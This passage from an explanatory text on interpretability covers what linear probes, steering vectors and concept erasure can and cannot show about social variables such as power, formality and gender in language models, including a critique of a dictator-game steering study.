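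The training prompts also describe a neighbour. "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich" and "I'm rich, my neighbor is poor" contain the same words, so a probe that only counts words can't tell them apart. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti report that the probes still worked on confusing prompts such as "I'm poor, but my rich neighbor thinks I'm wealthy". The activations therefore reflect who has the property and not just that someone has it, although a phrase like "I'm poor" is a strong local cue. A probe for a relation such as power would also have to compare two people.

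### Why readable information may have no effect

A probe can read information that doesn't affect a model's output, because the later layers respond to only some of the directions in an activation. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a partial case of this in Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder to break activations into features, then compared the features most important to a truth probe with those most important to the model. The two sets overlapped by about 12 per cent. Removing features important to both changed up to 27 per cent of the model's answers, while removing the same number of features important only to the probe changed 6 per cent. Removing random features changed 1 per cent.

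Probes can also perform poorly on activations that affect a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the image patches containing the objects, but changing the activations there had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, changing the same patches' activations did affect the answer, even though probes read the count poorly. So a weak probe doesn't show that a layer is irrelevant to a model's social behaviour.

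Researchers can test whether the model's behaviour follows the label without changing any activations. In the study of Japanese honorifics, Florian Braun treats an accurate probe as a sign of a confound if changing the scenario rarely changes the model's choice. But the model might represent the register accurately and fail to act on it. Behaviour that follows the label doesn't prove that the model uses the probed direction either, because another representation could be responsible.

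### What adding a direction shows

Steering shows that a direction can change the output, but not that the model normally uses it. Suppose the model's next answer depends only on the first of two coordinates. Adding (1, 0) then has the same effect as adding (1, 5), although the two vectors are 79 degrees apart. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that infinitely many directions have equivalent effects for this reason. This may be why several different vectors could make Gemma's replies more casual.

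Random vectors are a useful control but can be too easy to beat. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a vector for one task with other vectors of the same length. In a Llama model, the right vector had an effect of 0.82 on a normalized scale, and the four alternatives ranged from −0.32 to 0.09. In a Qwen model, the right vector had an effect of 0.54 and a random vector only 0.18, but three structured vectors had larger effects, from 0.61 to 0.67. A power direction should therefore have to beat directions for formality, sentiment and confidence, as well as random ones.

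The same experiment changed which output label stood for which answer. Without steering, the models used the new labels correctly, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old label. If steering for power makes a model choose "A" when A means "Amelia is in charge", the researcher should check that it makes the model choose "B" when B has that meaning instead.

### What removing a direction shows

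Projection removal tests whether the model needs a direction. Even if removing the direction changes nothing in the model's behavior, the model may still use the property. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) explains why. Suppose an activation stores rank twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but the model and a new probe can still read rank from the second coordinate.

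Removing one direction may not remove the information it carries, because other directions can carry it too. Jiang tested this with small networks on formal tasks, such as tracking whether the number of 1s in a string is odd or even. In 58 of 60 runs, a new probe trained after one direction was removed came within 0.02 of the original accuracy. Removing the authority direction barely changed Gemma-4's answers, but Gemma-4 may still use information about authority from other directions. A large change wouldn't show that the information was only in the removed direction, because the model may depend on that direction even when the information survives elsewhere.

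Concept erasure tries to remove everything that a linear probe can use to detect a concept. One version, iterative nullspace projection, fits a probe, removes its direction, and fits another probe to what remains, until a new probe does no better than guessing. The researcher then runs the model without these directions. For comparison, she also needs to run it without the same number of random directions, because removing many directions can damage the model whatever they represent.

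Full erasure reversed the conclusion for some tasks. On the odd-or-even task and a related one, the networks lost at most 4.9 per cent of their performance when one direction was removed. Full erasure reduced performance by 78 to 98 per cent in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while removing random directions reduced it by less than 4 per cent. Two larger pretrained models, with 130 and 160 million parameters, lost 89 and 71 per cent on the odd-or-even task, although the erasure was usually incomplete. One small network still solved the task after erasure, even though a new probe could no longer read the answer. It may have kept the information in a nonlinear form, which this method does not remove. None of these tasks was social, and the models were far smaller than current chat models.

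Erasing one social property can also erase another, because social properties are correlated. In the earlier example, where 80 per cent of high-power texts and 20 per cent of low-power texts were formal, each activation had one coordinate for power and one for formality. If the researcher wants to erase formality, she trains a probe, which finds the formality coordinate, and removes that coordinate. But the power coordinate still predicts formality with 80 per cent accuracy, so the next probe finds it and she removes it too. If the model then stops deferring to superiors, she might conclude that deference depends on formality, even though she has also erased power. With balanced texts, she would remove only the formality coordinate.

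### Social variables in a dictator game

Sociologists have begun to use these methods to study how social variables affect a model's decisions. In *Computational Basis of Large Language Models' Decision Making in Social Simulation*, Ma (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B play the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another. Both players started with $20. The prompts varied the dictator's gender and age, whether the rules allowed taking money as well as giving it, and whether the dictator would meet the other player afterwards.

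In 1,000 games without steering, 571 replies passed an arithmetic check. The dictator gave nothing in 35 per cent of these and $10 in the other 65 per cent. Expecting to meet the other player, the variable most similar to social closeness, multiplied the odds of giving by about 2.3. The dictator's gender had no clear effect.

Ma turned each variable into a vector by taking a difference of means, such as the average activation for female dictators minus that for male ones. The other variables were random, so their effects should mostly cancel. To remove the remaining overlap between, say, gender and age, Ma subtracted the part of the gender vector that lay along the age vector:

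v(gender without age) = v(gender) − [v(gender) · v(age) / ‖v(age)‖²] v(age)

If the gender vector is (3, 1) and the age vector is (0, 2), the fraction is 2/4, and subtracting half the age vector gives (3, 1) − (0, 1) = (3, 0), which is perpendicular to the age vector. Ma then computed a decision vector, the average activation for giving $10 minus the average for giving nothing. Ma kept only the part of the cleaned gender vector that lay along this decision vector, in order to change the decision without changing anything else, such as the style of the reply.

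This last step removes what was specific to gender. Any projection onto the decision vector is a multiple of the decision vector, so the projected vector for age would have had the same or the opposite direction and differed only in length. Adding the projected vector should make male and female dictators both more generous or both less generous, but it shouldn't directly change the difference between them.

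Ma tried 1,891 combinations of layer and steering strength, with 1,000 games for each, and used a regression to measure how much more likely female dictators were to give. The gender coefficient was statistically significant in 320 runs (17 per cent) and positive in 315 of those, even when the steering was meant to reduce it. The coefficient had almost no correlation with steering strength (a correlation below 0.05). In 284 of the 320 runs, no other variable changed significantly, which Ma takes as evidence that the vectors control separate variables.

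These numbers are close to what we would expect if steering did not change how gender affects the decision. Without steering, the coefficient was 0.21 with a standard error of about 0.19. If it had stayed at 0.21 in every run, random variation would have made it significantly positive in about a fifth of them and significantly negative in about one in a thousand. The other variables would also have stayed the same. The number of replies that passed the arithmetic check rose from 571 to an average of 615, but it varied between runs only about as much as chance would predict. The study is a useful template for turning social variables into vectors, but it provides little evidence that those vectors control how gender affects the decision. A better test would add the whole cleaned vector and compare it with random vectors of the same length.

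### When does steering fail?

Joschka Braun points out that a steering vector with a positive effect on average may have no effect on some examples and the opposite effect on others. In his experiments with Llama-2-7B-Chat, steering was more reliable when the two classes overlapped less along the steering direction. He also built vectors for each behaviour from seven kinds of prompt. These vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and they tended to succeed or fail on the same behaviours. This suggests that reliability depends more on the behaviour than on the exact wording of the training prompts.

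Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a number that predicts success before anyone tries steering. They tested 38 datasets of multiple-choice questions on six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. The best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖μ⁺ − μ⁻‖² / [Tr(Σ⁺) + Tr(Σ⁻)]

The numerator is the squared distance between the class averages. Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariances of the two classes, and Tr adds up the variances of all the coordinates. In the first two-number example of power, the averages are 3 apart and the variances add up to 2, so the ratio is 9/2 = 4.5. In the version where formality overlaps with power, the variances add up to 4 and the ratio falls to 2.25.

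This ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with the effect of steering, so it accounted for a little over half of the variation. The agreement between individual difference vectors, which Joschka Braun had found to be predictive, predicted the effect almost as well. In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched that direction. Steering may therefore fail when noise makes the estimated direction inaccurate, though Bhattarai and Alhanai note that their results for real models are only correlations.

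*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) seems to contradict this. Across 50 behaviours, the size of the separation between positive and negative examples explained only 0.2 per cent of the variation in how strongly the steered model showed the behaviour. But the paper didn't divide the separation by the spread within each class, and it measured the strength of the trait in the output rather than the change in preference between fixed answers. It isn't clear which of these differences explains the disagreement, so a high ratio of separation to spread may be a poor guide to steering the tone of a whole reply.

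The ratio also can't show what a vector controls, since a vector that mainly makes the model write "sir" could have a high ratio.
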